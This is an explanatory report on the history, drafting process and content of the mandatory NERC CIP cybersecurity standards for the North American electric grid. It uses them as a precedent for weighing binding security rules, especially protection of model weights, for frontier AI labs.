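# Mandatory Cybersecurity Standards for the North American Electric Grid as a Precedent for Binding AI Security Rules

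## How grid security rules became law

The companies that run the high-voltage electric grid in the United States and much of Canada must follow cybersecurity rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. A nonprofit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts and enforces them, though in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them first. Auditors check companies against the text of the standards, and companies that fall short may be fined. The CIP standards became binding in 2008. For about forty years before the first enforceable grid standards, utilities ran the grid on voluntary guidelines they had agreed among themselves.

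Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are in something like the utilities' old position. Several have published frameworks promising to tighten security as their models grow more capable. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note that these promises are not legally binding and argue that market incentives alone may not be enough to keep out the most capable attackers, national governments. A lab racing its rivals may see security as something that slows it down, and it has less reason to accept the delay if it believes they are not doing the same. Much of the worry is about model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Mitch, Malone and colleagues list electricity, nuclear energy and health care among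 the industries where the federal government already mandates security standards. The history of the electricity rules is therefore relevant to both supporters and opponents of similar rules for AI.

### Some terms

The bulk electric system is the high-voltage generation and transmission network. (The term in US law is "bulk-power system"; the difference rarely matters here.) The full definition has many inclusions and exclusions, but Conway, in *Looking at the Ukraine cyber-attacks through the various lenses of NERC CIP*, simplifies it to transmission facilities at 100 kilovolts and above, generation, and the control centers that run them. The lower-voltage lines that carry power to streets and houses are the distribution system, most of which the states regulate and the CIP standards don't cover.

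Much of the equipment that the CIP standards protect is operational technology, meaning computers that control machinery. An intruder in a substation's control system may be able to open a circuit breaker and cut power to a town, which is why security for these systems covers locks and fences as well as passwords.

A company can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking any law. A mandatory standard is one that the law requires named parties to follow, with penalties for violations. A consensus standard is one whose text the interested parties agreed on, usually by ballot, and it can be voluntary or mandatory. The CIP standards are consensus standards that became mandatory.

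### Voluntary rules, 1965 to 2003

On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut off 30 million people in the northeastern United States and southeastern Ontario. Congress did not enact a 1967 bill that would have created a council on power coordination, but the proposal spurred the industry to develop its own, according to NERC's *Milestones*, a history of the standards. Utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council, as NERC was then called, on June 1, 1968. It maintained planning guides, and a separate utility organization maintained operating guides until the two organizations merged in 1980. Utilities followed both sets of guides voluntarily.

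New York City lost power in July 1977, and this time Congress passed a law. It let the federal government propose reliability standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never used that authority.

NERC itself came to think that this was not enough. In 1987 it rewrote its operating guides to separate what a utility "shall" do from what it "should" do, although a utility that ignored a "shall" still faced no legal penalty. In 1992 its board stated for the first time that conformance ought to be mandatory, but it had no authority to require it. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, some members of the western regional council voluntarily signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain standards. The following year, a Department of Energy task force and a panel convened by NERC both concluded that the rules had to be enforceable, that an independent self-regulatory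 organization should write and enforce them, and that this would take an act of Congress. Eight years later, Congress passed more or less that system, which is still in place.

Both 1997 groups pointed to competition as the reason voluntary rules had stopped working. The law had begun to require owners of transmission lines to open them to other companies, and Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout* dates inconsistent compliance with NERC's policies to the late 1990s. Each company pays for its own tree trimming and operator training, but a blackout that starts with a careless company spreads to its neighbors. Peer pressure is more likely to keep companies compliant when they are regional monopolies than when they compete for customers. Mitch and colleagues make a similar argument about AI labs, though utilities, unlike the labs, had a few decades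 of relative calm before competition arrived.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The blackout began a few minutes after 4 p.m. Eastern time. It cut off 61,800 megawatts of load across eight US states and Ontario and affected an estimated 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the *Interim Report* (2003) of the joint US-Canada task force. A later Canadian government report, *After the Blackout* (2015), puts the economic losses at $4 billion to $10 billion.

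The blackout of August 14, 2003 began when heavily loaded transmission lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too, so a local fault can spread a long way unless operators notice and act. In 2003 they did not notice in time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its state that day, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators who were supposed to monitor the wider grid. NERC's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), calls the causes preventable and places responsibility on the organizations that were supposed to keep the lines clear.

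Just after the 2003 blackout, NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told the trade magazine ENR that either someone had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that the task force found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages. This reflected poorly on the voluntary system, whose purpose after 1965 was to learn from past blackouts. The task force's most important recommendation was that the US government make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

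According to NERC's chronology, Ontario made NERC's policies and standards mandatory in May 2002, fifteen months before the blackout. Ontario lost power anyway, because the failure began in Ohio, where the same rules were still voluntary. On a shared network, a jurisdiction's binding rules do not protect it from failures that begin in a neighboring jurisdiction without such rules.

None of this was a cyberattack. Almost a decade after the first mandatory standards took effect, Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* reported that nobody had yet attributed any North American outage to one. But the task force did discuss the possibility. It noted, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force*, that utilities had designed their remote control systems to stand alone but had since linked many of them to the internet for business reasons, which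 exposed them to outside attack. Its recommendations included better cyber and physical security, some way below the call for mandatory rules.

### The Energy Policy Act and section 215

Pat Wood, then FERC's chairman and a member of the task force, said FERC could not take on its most important role, overseeing mandatory reliability standards, until Congress passed an energy bill. Congress did not pass one until the following year. The Energy Policy Act of August 8, 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the statute under which FERC regulates electricity.

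Under Section 215, FERC certifies a single "electric reliability organization", which writes the standards and submits them to FERC for approval. Approved standards bind the users, owners and operators of the bulk electric system. The organization enforces them under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also enforce them independently. FERC cannot write a standard itself. If it sees a gap, it can order the organization to submit a new or modified standard on a specific matter, but it must then wait for the text, which goes through an industry ballot.

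FERC certified NERC for this role on July 20, 2006, and on January 1, 2007 the Council became a Corporation. NERC had spent 2004 turning its old policies and planning standards into 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 on a voluntary basis. Those 90 made up most of the set that it filed with FERC a year later. A utility that had followed the voluntary rules would therefore have found much of the first mandatory set familiar, but not necessarily the work of proving its compliance to an auditor.

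In March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards then before it and ordered changes to 56 of those 83. In April it approved agreements by which NERC delegated monitoring and enforcement to eight regional entities. The 83 standards, which covered the planning and operation of the grid, became enforceable on June 18, 2007, and violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The cybersecurity standards were still under review.

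### How cybersecurity came in

FERC's authority over reliability includes approving mandatory cybersecurity standards, as FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* explains. But work on the cyber rules began well before the Act, and before the blackout too. The chronology comes from *Cyber Standards Final Rule* (Mix and Brenton, 2008), workshop slides by a NERC manager and the security director of the Texas grid operator. In May 2002 FERC sent a request to an industry advisory group on infrastructure protection. By the end of July FERC had a set of security standards for companies in the electricity market, which it published as an appendix to a proposed rule on market design.

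The industry then moved to write its own rules. In 2003 The Register reported that NERC had proposed a cyber standard based on the same broad standards that the government was considering, and remarked that power companies prefer to regulate themselves. The proposal would require companies to train staff, write security policies and identify their critical cyber assets. The industry approved this interim standard, Urgent Action 1200, in June, and NERC's board adopted it on August 13, 2003, the day before the blackout. NERC had no legal power to make companies comply, although The Register had called the proposal mandatory, and FERC later described the standard as voluntary. The industry renewed it in 2004 and 2005.

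The formal request for a permanent replacement also predates the blackout, by three months. After that things went slowly:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| May 2003 | Request for a permanent cyber standard |
| June 2004 | Drafting starts |
| March 2006 | Industry approves eight CIP standards |
| June 2006 | They replace Urgent Action 1200, still without legal force |
| August 2006 | NERC submits them to FERC |
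| July 2007 | FERC proposes to approve them |
| January 2008 | FERC issues Order 706 |
| April 2008 | Order 706 takes effect |

That is almost five years from request to legal force, and NERC's implementation plan then gave companies a three-year phase-in to reach full compliance.

In Order 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), FERC approved all eight standards as NERC had filed them, but also told NERC to change them. The standards ranged from identifying critical computer systems to recovering them after an incident. They contained 160 requirements, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)* (Binder, 2008), a FERC staff presentation.

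The changes FERC ordered show how a standard can be mandatory in name and still leave the decision with the company. FERC ordered NERC to remove the phrase "reasonable business judgment" from the filed text, along with exceptions for "acceptance of risk", under which a company could decide to live with a danger instead of dealing with it. A narrower exception survived for cases where compliance was not technically feasible, but a company using it would need a plan to limit the resulting risk, approval from senior management and oversight from its regional entity. FERC also required outside review of the lists on which companies named their critical assets, because a company could otherwise leave critical assets off its list.

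FERC let the flawed standards take effect and stay in force until it approved better ones, though it could have sent them back until NERC had fixed all these problems. The grid got binding rules sooner, but those rules started out with loopholes that FERC had already identified.

### Canada

Transmission lines cross the U.S. border, but FERC's orders don't apply beyond it. Congress therefore authorized an organization that would span North America, with FERC supervising it only in the United States. NERC sought recognition separately from eight provinces and from Canada's National Energy Board, and by the end of 2006 it had signed memorandums with the Board and with Ontario, Québec and Nova Scotia. With this arrangement, authorities on each side of the border can make the same standards binding under their own laws.

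Ontario had mandatory standards five years before the United States did. Québec had none in 2003, though its public utility applied NERC's standards voluntarily, and the province passed its own law, Bill 52, in 2006, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*. Sharing standards across the border would be much harder if a US agency wrote them, since a Canadian province would then have to adopt a foreign government's rules. That seems a real advantage of using a nonprofit, whatever one thinks of letting an industry draft its own regulation.

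### What it took to pass the law

Binding rules followed the 2003 blackout, but not the earlier ones. The 1965 blackout led to a voluntary council, the 1977 blackout to a legal power that nobody used, and the 1996 blackouts to some contracts and two expert reports. The 2003 blackout was the largest, which may be most of the explanation. But by then a detailed proposal already existed, and the industry's own reliability body had been asking for enforceable rules for more than a decade. With only one case, it is impossible to tell how much each factor mattered or whether a binding rule needs a disaster.

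Cybersecurity rules became binding without a cyber disaster. The pressure for the 2005 Act came from a blackout caused by failures in tree trimming and operator awareness, and the Act gave FERC the power to approve cyber rules as part of a general power over reliability. NERC was already drafting cyber standards, so it had some to file within about a year of the Act. It is hard to say whether binding cyber rules would have come without the blackout. Perhaps they would have, in a narrower form, because FERC was already trying to attach security standards to its market rules in 2002.

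This history both supports and weakens the case for binding AI security rules. Mitch and colleagues observe that, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power, there is little precedent to show how a private company's security lapse could do great harm to society. An advocate of binding rules can fairly answer that no cyberattack had blacked out any part of North America by 2005 either. But legislators in 2005 knew what a blackout was like, and a cyberattack was another possible cause. People still disagree about how bad the result of stolen model weights would be. If the grid is any guide, a security mandate for AI labs is more likely to pass as part of a law about an AI harm the public has already felt than as a law about stolen weights.

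## Industry-written rules with federal approval

Section 215 provides for binding rules for the grid, which the industry mostly writes itself. Volunteers from utilities and other interested companies draft each CIP standard, the industry votes on it, and FERC decides whether it becomes binding. The CIP standards are therefore both consensus-based and mandatory, which sets them apart from three other types of rule.

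| Type | Who writes it | Must companies follow it? | Example from the grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary guideline | An expert body | No | NERC's May 2026 guideline on connecting data centers |
| Voluntary consensus standard | Interested parties, who also vote on it | No | Urgent Action 1200, the interim cyber standard of 2003 |
| Consensus-drafted binding standard | Interested parties, subject to a government agency's approval | Yes | The CIP standards |
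| Agency regulation | The agency, after public comment | Yes | FERC's rules on how NERC must operate |

The CIP standards are still developed much as voluntary standards are. Until 2023, NERC's rules required it to keep its accreditation from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States. NERC then dropped the requirement, partly because its standards are mandatory, but kept most of the balloting method. FERC had never insisted on accreditation. In 2006 it called an ANSI-style process open and balanced, but added, "we are concerned about the time it may take".

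### From request to ballot

Anyone can ask for a new standard by submitting a standard authorization request. According to NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper on reforming the process, a Standards Committee elected by the industry can then accept the request, send it back, reject it, or wait for more technical work. If the committee accepts it, the public has 30 days to comment.

A drafting team of industry volunteers, who sometimes serve for years, then takes over. Many people in the industry wrongly believe that NERC's staff write the standards, according to Power Magazine. The team revises the request in light of the comments, gets the committee's permission to start drafting, and posts a draft for at least 45 days.

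Voters cast their ballots in the last ten days of that period. They come from ten segments: transmission owners, regional grid operators, utilities that serve customers, utilities that depend on other companies' lines, generators, electricity marketers, large customers, small customers, government bodies, and regional entities. At least 75% of those who signed up for the ballot must respond, and at least two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favor.

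The weighting keeps a large segment from outvoting the others. NERC calculates the share of "yes" votes within each segment and then averages across segments. Suppose only three segments vote. Transmission owners vote 60 to 20 in favor, generators vote 36 to 24 against, and large customers vote 9 to 1 in favor. The shares are 75%, 40% and 90%, which average 68.3%, so the standard passes, although only 62% of the voters supported it. The ten customers count for as much as the 80 transmission owners. A segment with fewer than ten voters has less weight, because each voter counts for a tenth of a segment. Abstentions don't affect the result, and a "no" vote counts only if it includes a written comment.

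If the draft fails, the team revises it and holds another comment period and another ballot. NERC's reform task force calls this cycle "Lather, Rinse, Repeat". Once the team has a version it doesn't intend to change, it holds a final ballot, in which earlier votes stand unless the voter changes them. Since 2023 the team can skip that ballot if the previous one reached 85%.

An approved standard goes to NERC's board of trustees. The law requires NERC to be independent of the companies it regulates, so the board is more than another industry committee. If the board adopts the standard, NERC files it with FERC and with the authorities in Canada.

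The board can also bypass a failed ballot. Section 321 of NERC's rules allows it to complete a standard that responds to a regulator's order when the usual process has not produced one. The board had this power for over a decade before first using it in 2024. It used it twice that year, once to address whether solar plants and similar generators stay connected during grid disturbances and once to address how power plants prepare for extreme cold. FERC has since approved the standards from both cases. Although neither case involved a security standard, they show that the industry can delay a standard FERC has ordered but can't necessarily block it.

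### What FERC can do to the text

Section 215, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, gives FERC three powers over a standard:

- It can approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not on how the standard affects competition.
- It must remand a standard, meaning send it back to NERC, if it disapproves of any part.
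- It can order NERC to submit a new or modified standard on "a specific matter".

FERC's regulations, in the eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2026), let the agency set a deadline when it remands or orders a standard. In July 2026, for example, FERC (2026) gave NERC until the end of the year to file standards on connecting data centers and other large computing facilities.

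None of these powers lets FERC itself edit a standard's text. A remand leaves the grid without the new rule while it is being revised, so FERC often approves an imperfect standard and orders changes to it at the same time, as it did with the first CIP standards in 2008.

FERC has more power over NERC as an organization. It approves NERC's budget, can propose changes to its rules, and can start proceedings that might end in decertifying it. But the country would then need a new standards organization, so decertification is not a practical response to one weak standard.

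### How long three standards took

On April 16, 2013, attackers cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, then fired rifles at its transformers, disabling 17 of them. NERC's *Statement in Response to Grid Vulnerability* notes that no customers lost power. The attack received little national attention until The Wall Street Journal described it in February 2014. A month later, FERC gave NERC 90 days to file a physical security standard, which became CIP-014.

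Two later standards deal with cyber threats. CIP-013 covers the supply chain, since an attacker might tamper with equipment or software before a utility installs it. FERC asked for this standard in Order 829. Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News* describes the order as covering hardware, software and services for industrial control systems. CIP-015 requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks so they can notice intruders who have already got past the perimeter.

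| Step | CIP-014: physical security | CIP-013: supply chain | CIP-015: internal monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FERC orders a standard | March 2014 | July 2016 (Order 829) | January 2023 (Order 887) |
| NERC files it | May 2014 | September 2017 | June 2024 |
| FERC approves it | November 2014 (Order 802) | October 2018 (Order 850) | June 2025 (Order 907) |
| Companies must first comply | October 2015 | October 2020 | October 2028 |
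| Time from order to compliance | About 1 year 7 months | About 4 years 3 months | About 5 years 9 months |

The October 2028 date for CIP-015 applies to control centers. Other sites have until 2030.

Industry drafts and votes on a standard between FERC's order and NERC's filing. This took less than three months for CIP-014, fourteen months for CIP-013 and seventeen months for CIP-015. Some of the professionals Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed for *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* cited CIP-015 as a quick case, developed in about a year. But it is the slowest of the three to reach compliance, because FERC took another year to approve it and companies then got more than three years to prepare.

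Other recent CIP standards also show that consensus drafting is only part of the delay. NERC filed a set of standards on virtualization, the practice of running several simulated computers on one machine, in July 2024. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). None of the 45 months between filing and the effective date went to balloting. The industry still influences the phase-in, because it votes on the implementation plan that comes with each standard. An agency writing its own rules would also have to review comments and give companies time to install equipment, but it might choose a shorter phase-in than the companies would.

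The revision of CIP-014 went much more slowly than the original. In December 2022, after more attacks on substations, FERC told NERC to study whether the standard was adequate. NERC found that companies were inconsistent in how they decided which sites were critical. The industry then voted on a revised version, CIP-014-4, with these results, from NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026):

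| Ballot closed | Weighted approval |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | 11.67% |
| November 2024 | 47.37% |
| July 2025 | 57.27% |
| May 2026 | 79.21% |

FERC gave its approval on September 10, 2026 (FERC, *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting*, 2026), almost four years after it had asked for the study.

The obvious difference is the deadline. In 2014 FERC ordered a standard within 90 days, but in 2022 it ordered only a study, so the industry had no deadline to agree on a revision. FERC did set a deadline for the next version of CIP-015, which got 84.33% approval on its first ballot. But deadlines don't always work, since the two standards that NERC's board had to complete itself in 2024 were also responses to FERC orders.

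### Why let the industry write the rules?

Grid operators know which security rules could themselves cause an outage. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes sense in an office but could shut out a control room operator during an emergency. CIP-007, the standard on system security, therefore lets companies raise an alert instead. Compliance costs can also harm reliability. One drafter told Sahin and colleagues that they could put small black-start generators, which help restart the grid after a blackout, out of business. An agency could learn such things from public comments, but it would need enough expertise to tell serious warnings from excuses.

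The other main argument is that companies are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. NERC reports that few of its standards face a challenge after filing, and that regulators tend to approve them faster than other types of regulation. NERC is not a neutral judge of its own model, and the lack of challenges could also mean that the standards require little. But legal challenges can delay a rule for years, so agreement during drafting may save time later.

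The companies value the arrangement. When NERC surveyed them and other interested parties in 2025, many wanted to keep the ballot and the two-thirds threshold, even though they complained about almost everything else, including the voting software. According to Power Magazine, an early request from the industry was "Tell us what, don't tell us how". Companies that draft the rules are well placed to get rules of that kind, which may or may not improve security.

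### What can go wrong

The ballot gives companies a chance to weaken a rule before FERC sees it. It is hard to prove that they do, since nobody knows what FERC would have written instead. But FERC's approvals of all three standards in the table came with orders to change them:

- CIP-014 applied to substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC told NERC to remove the word, which NERC had not defined, because companies might use it to exclude important sites.
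- CIP-013 left out the systems that control or monitor electronic access to the protected network. FERC told NERC to include them.
- CIP-015 left out such systems when they sit outside the protected perimeter, along with systems that control physical access, such as badge readers. FERC told NERC to include them too.

In the last two cases, NERC filed a standard that omitted electronic access systems, FERC ordered it to add them, and several years later NERC filed another standard with a similar gap. An attacker who takes over one of these systems might be able to use it to get inside the perimeter. NERC may have had respectable reasons for the omissions, such as cost, but FERC did not find them good enough. The supply chain rules are still not settled; FERC ordered further work on them in *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025).

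Drafters may also protect their employers. An experienced drafter told Sahin and colleagues that people from small utilities join drafting teams to keep "low-impact" systems, which have the lightest requirements, out of new standards. They don't always succeed. CIP-003-11, which NERC filed in December 2024 and FERC approved in March 2026, adds protections against a coordinated attack on those systems.

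The weighted ballot is less balanced in practice than on paper. A company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment for which they qualify, so a utility that owns power plants, transmission lines and a retail business can vote several times, and sometimes casts conflicting votes. Membership of the ballot body fell 15% between 2017 and 2024, and four of the ten segments have never had enough members to carry full weight. The two customer segments are persistently short of members, although customers pay for the security measures and suffer the blackouts. The task force also found that some people vote "no" because they haven't read the draft.

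Making standards mandatory seems to have made consensus harder to reach. A company that could be fined has good reason to argue over the wording, and the task force blames repeated failed ballots partly on voters who read drafts with compliance in mind. Volunteers with the right expertise are also hard to find, and replacing a drafter can take two to three months.

### Attempts at reform

NERC has already tried modest changes. The 2023 revision that ended the accreditation requirement also allowed shorter comment periods in later rounds and let the board order a standard on its own initiative. NERC says the revision saved only a little time.

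In February 2025 the board asked a task force for more ambitious changes, and that July the task force put forward several options. One would have replaced the mass ballot with a standing group of 22 representatives, two from each of eleven sectors. Another would have abolished the ballot and had NERC publish drafts, take comments and decide for itself, much as FERC does with its own regulations. This second option would have made the CIP standards similar to agency-written rules, except that a nonprofit would still have written them.

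The resulting proposals are milder. The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026, and NERC published draft rules to implement them in May. The proposals would keep the ballot but move it to the end of the process, where it would confirm a consensus built through earlier rounds of comments. A new subcommittee would replace the Standards Committee and could pause or stop a project at any stage. The two customer segments would merge, as would the generator and marketer segments, and a broader "public interest" segment would replace the government one. According to Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, NERC would also set priorities among proposed standards twice a year. NERC is also exploring whether AI could write a "version zero" of each standard for people to revise.

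These changes could reduce the number of failed ballots, but they would do less to shorten the time between filing and compliance, which accounts for most of the delay in CIP-015. Under the existing process, the ballot body must first approve the new standards manual by a two-thirds vote. NERC planned to bring the full set of rule changes to its board in spring 2027, more than two years after the board created the task force, and FERC would then have to approve them.

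## What the standards require and whom they cover

In June 2025, about 1,673 US companies had to follow the CIP standards, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Their duties vary. A company that runs a control center for a large part of the grid must meet nearly every requirement, while the owner of one small power plant may have to meet little more than two of the standards.

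These are the US versions as of December 2026. All are in force except CIP-015.

| Standard | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| CIP-002-5.1a | Sort computer systems by their possible impact on the grid |
| CIP-003-9 | Set security policies and name who is responsible; protect low-impact systems |
| CIP-004-7 | Screen and train staff, and control their access |
| CIP-005-7 | Control what crosses the electronic perimeter around a protected network |
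| CIP-006-6 | Control physical access to protected computers |
| CIP-007-6 | Secure each system: network ports, patches, malicious code, logs |
| CIP-008-6 | Plan for cyber incidents and report them |
| CIP-009-6 | Plan how to restore systems after a failure or attack |
| CIP-010-4 | Track changes to systems and look for vulnerabilities |
| CIP-011-3 | Protect sensitive information about the systems |
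| CIP-012-2 | Protect data sent between control centers |
| CIP-013-2 | Manage risks from suppliers |
| CIP-014-3 | Protect critical substations and control centers from physical attack |
| CIP-015-1 | Monitor traffic inside protected networks |

The standards change often. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026), a notice from one of the regional entities, lists new versions of eleven of them for July 2028. Ontario uses the same standards, but they sometimes take effect there on different dates. CIP-003-9 became enforceable in Ontario in July 2026, three months later than in the United States, according to IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026), a schedule from the province's grid operator.

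### Two ways to write a requirement

A patch is a software update that fixes a security flaw. Under NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a company with medium- or high-impact systems has to handle patches in four steps:

1. Choose the sources, such as a vendor's website, that it will watch for new patches.
2. At least once every 35 calendar days, check which newly released patches apply to its equipment.
3. Within 35 days of finishing that check, install each applicable patch, or write or revise a dated plan to deal with the flaw in some other way.
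4. Carry out the plan on time, unless a designated senior manager or a delegate approves a revision or an extension.

If a vendor releases a patch just after the company has finished a check, the company need not look at it until day 35 or act until day 70. Even then it may have only a plan, and the standard does not limit how far the manager can extend the deadline. There is good reason for this flexibility, since installing a patch can mean restarting a machine that is helping to run a power plant.

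The 35-day cycle is a prescriptive requirement: it specifies exactly what the company must do. CIP-007 also has some outcome-based requirements, which state the result to be reached and leave the method to the company. One part reads "Mitigate the threat of detected malicious code". Another requires companies to "deploy method(s) to deter, detect, or prevent malicious code", which could mean antivirus software, switching off features that an attacker might use, or even a written policy. This rule is flexible but doesn't really require a result, because a company whose method failed to stop an attack would still have deployed one.

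The supply chain standard, CIP-013, is closer to the outcome-based kind because it largely lets the company choose its methods. It requires a company to write and follow a plan for managing the risks of what it buys for its medium- and high-impact systems. The plan must cover, among other things, how vendors will notify the company of incidents and known flaws, and how the company will check that software is genuine. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management*, guidance from the regional entity for Texas, also treats patching as part of supply chain security, because attackers often get in through flaws in other companies' software, though patching happens after the purchases that CIP-013 covers.

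FERC has no authority over vendors, so the rule applies to the companies that buy from them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) that the rules covered security terms in contracts and checks on whether suppliers keep to them. The rules did not cover working with suppliers to plan and test how to respond to an attack and recover from it.

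An auditor can easily check compliance with a prescriptive rule. If patch reviews are due every 35 days and a company's records show reviews on March 1 and April 10, the second was five days late. Auditors have no equally simple test of whether a supply chain plan is any good. Prescriptive rules also suit small companies that have few security specialists and want to know what they must do.

A fixed rule can put effort in the wrong place. A critic writing on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, points out that the patch rule applies regardless of how dangerous each flaw is. A company gets the same 70 days for a flaw attackers are already using as for one that hardly matters, and must keep records for both. An outcome-based rule would let it concentrate on the first. But such a rule could also let a company do very little, and a conscientious company couldn't be sure that an auditor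 would accept its approach.

### Which systems count

Under CIP-002, a company must rate each of its grid computer systems as high, medium or low impact, so a single company may have systems at all three levels. The criteria are mostly fixed numbers, which leaves companies less discretion than they had under the first CIP standards, when they drew up their own lists of critical assets. The main thresholds refer to generation within one interconnection, which is one of the three large, mostly independent grids in the contiguous United States.

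| Rating | Main examples | What applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Control centers that balance supply and demand for 3,000 megawatts or more | The full set of standards, with stricter versions of some controls |
| Medium | Systems that can affect 1,500 megawatts or more at one power plant; substations at 500 kilovolts or above | The full set of standards |
| Low | Systems at smaller plants and most other sites in the bulk electric system | CIP-002 and CIP-003 |

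Some requirements apply only to high-impact systems, such as reviewing a summary or sample of security logs at least every 15 days. For low-impact systems, companies need policies and plans on a few subjects, including physical security, electronic access and incident response. CIP-007, which sets patch deadlines, does not apply to companies that have only low-impact systems.

Most systems are low impact. GAO estimated that plants with medium-impact systems made up at most about 20% of the country's generating capacity at the end of 2017. NERC officials thought the true figure was lower, because an owner can divide a large plant's controls into separate systems that each run less than 1,500 megawatts. Regional planners and coordinators can move a smaller plant up to medium impact if they think its loss would endanger the grid, but FERC does not track which plants they have moved.

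The CIP standards do not cover most local distribution equipment, although a distribution company has duties for a few kinds of equipment that protect the wider grid, such as a system that can automatically cut off 300 megawatts or more of demand in an emergency. Nuclear plants follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules instead. No CIP standard covers customers' own devices, though GAO warned that an attacker might disrupt the grid by taking over large numbers of high-power, internet-connected appliances.

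### One large plant and ten small ones

Suppose a plant generates 1,600 megawatts and has one control system for all its units. That system is medium impact, so the owner must meet the full set of standards, including the patch deadlines.

Now take ten plants of 400 megawatts each, with ten owners and ten separate control systems. Together they generate 4,000 megawatts, two and a half times as much as the large plant. But each is well under 1,500 megawatts, so all ten systems are low impact and none has a patch deadline. If all ten owners bought the same control software, an attacker who found a flaw in it might be able to use it against all of them. (If one company ran all ten plants from a single control center, the center would be at least medium impact, because control centers have their own 1,500-megawatt threshold. The systems at the plants would still be low.)

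The owner of the large plant could also split its controls into two independent systems of 800 megawatts each. Both would then be low impact, and the full set of standards would no longer apply. NERC encourages owners to do this, partly because an attacker would have to break into two systems to shut down the whole plant. The split improves security if the two systems are different, but much less if they run the same software with the same flaw. The plant also loses the protection of the stricter rules.

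### The GAO review

GAO made both points about the threshold in a review that ran from January 2018 to August 2019. It also asked more broadly whether the CIP standards covered what a good security program should.

GAO compared the standards with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide for all kinds of critical infrastructure. The framework has five functions, divided into 23 categories and 108 subcategories. One GAO analyst compared the standards with each subcategory, and a second checked the results. A category counted as substantially covered if the standards addressed at least two-thirds of its subcategories, and as partially covered if they addressed between one-third and two-thirds. The comparison used the rules for medium- and high-impact systems, which are the strictest in the standards.

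| Function | Fully or substantially covered | Partially covered | Not covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify risks | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Protect systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Detect attacks | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Respond | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recover | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All categories | 8 | 12 | 3 |

The standards covered access control and incident planning best. They did not require companies to decide how much risk to accept, and their coverage of detection was partial throughout.

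NERC disputed the result. Its own experts had found much more overlap. It cited a 2011 GAO report, which found that the standards, together with NERC's guidance, mostly covered an earlier NIST list of controls. NERC also argued that mandatory rules have a different purpose from a voluntary framework, because auditors must be able to check them. GAO kept its findings, replying that the newer framework was broader.

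NERC's point about auditing is fair, since "Decide how much risk you can tolerate" is good advice but would be hard to enforce as a rule. That point explains the gaps in risk strategy better than the gaps in detection, where a rule can require a company to collect and review certain data. NERC has since written such a rule, CIP-015. GAO compared two texts, so its scores don't measure how secure any utility was.

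GAO's more serious finding is that the threshold ignored scattered attacks. NERC had based the 1,500-megawatt figure partly on its rules for reserve power, which require enough spare generation to cover the worst single failure. It also assumed that neighboring regions could make up part of a loss. FERC staff could not give GAO any other supporting analysis.

That reasoning suits storms and equipment failures, which usually take out one large thing at a time. An attacker can choose several targets at once, and neighbors may have little power to spare if they have lost plants too. Ten small losses in ten regions might still be easier to absorb than one large one, since each region has its own reserves, but nobody had analyzed whether this was true. FERC officials told GAO that they had considered a coordinated attack but lacked the information to build a credible scenario. GAO recommended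 that FERC evaluate the risk and then decide whether to change the threshold, and FERC agreed to do so. A security law that bound only the largest AI developers would need a similar analysis of the developers just below its threshold.

### New rules for low-impact systems

NERC and FERC have since added protections for low-impact systems, but the threshold in force is still 1,500 megawatts. NERC published a review of the low-impact criteria in October 2022. Two revisions of CIP-003 matter most for these systems.

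CIP-003-9 deals with vendors who connect remotely to low-impact systems, for example to maintain equipment. FERC approved the standard in March 2023 (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems*, 2023), and it took effect on April 1, 2026 (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026*, 2026).

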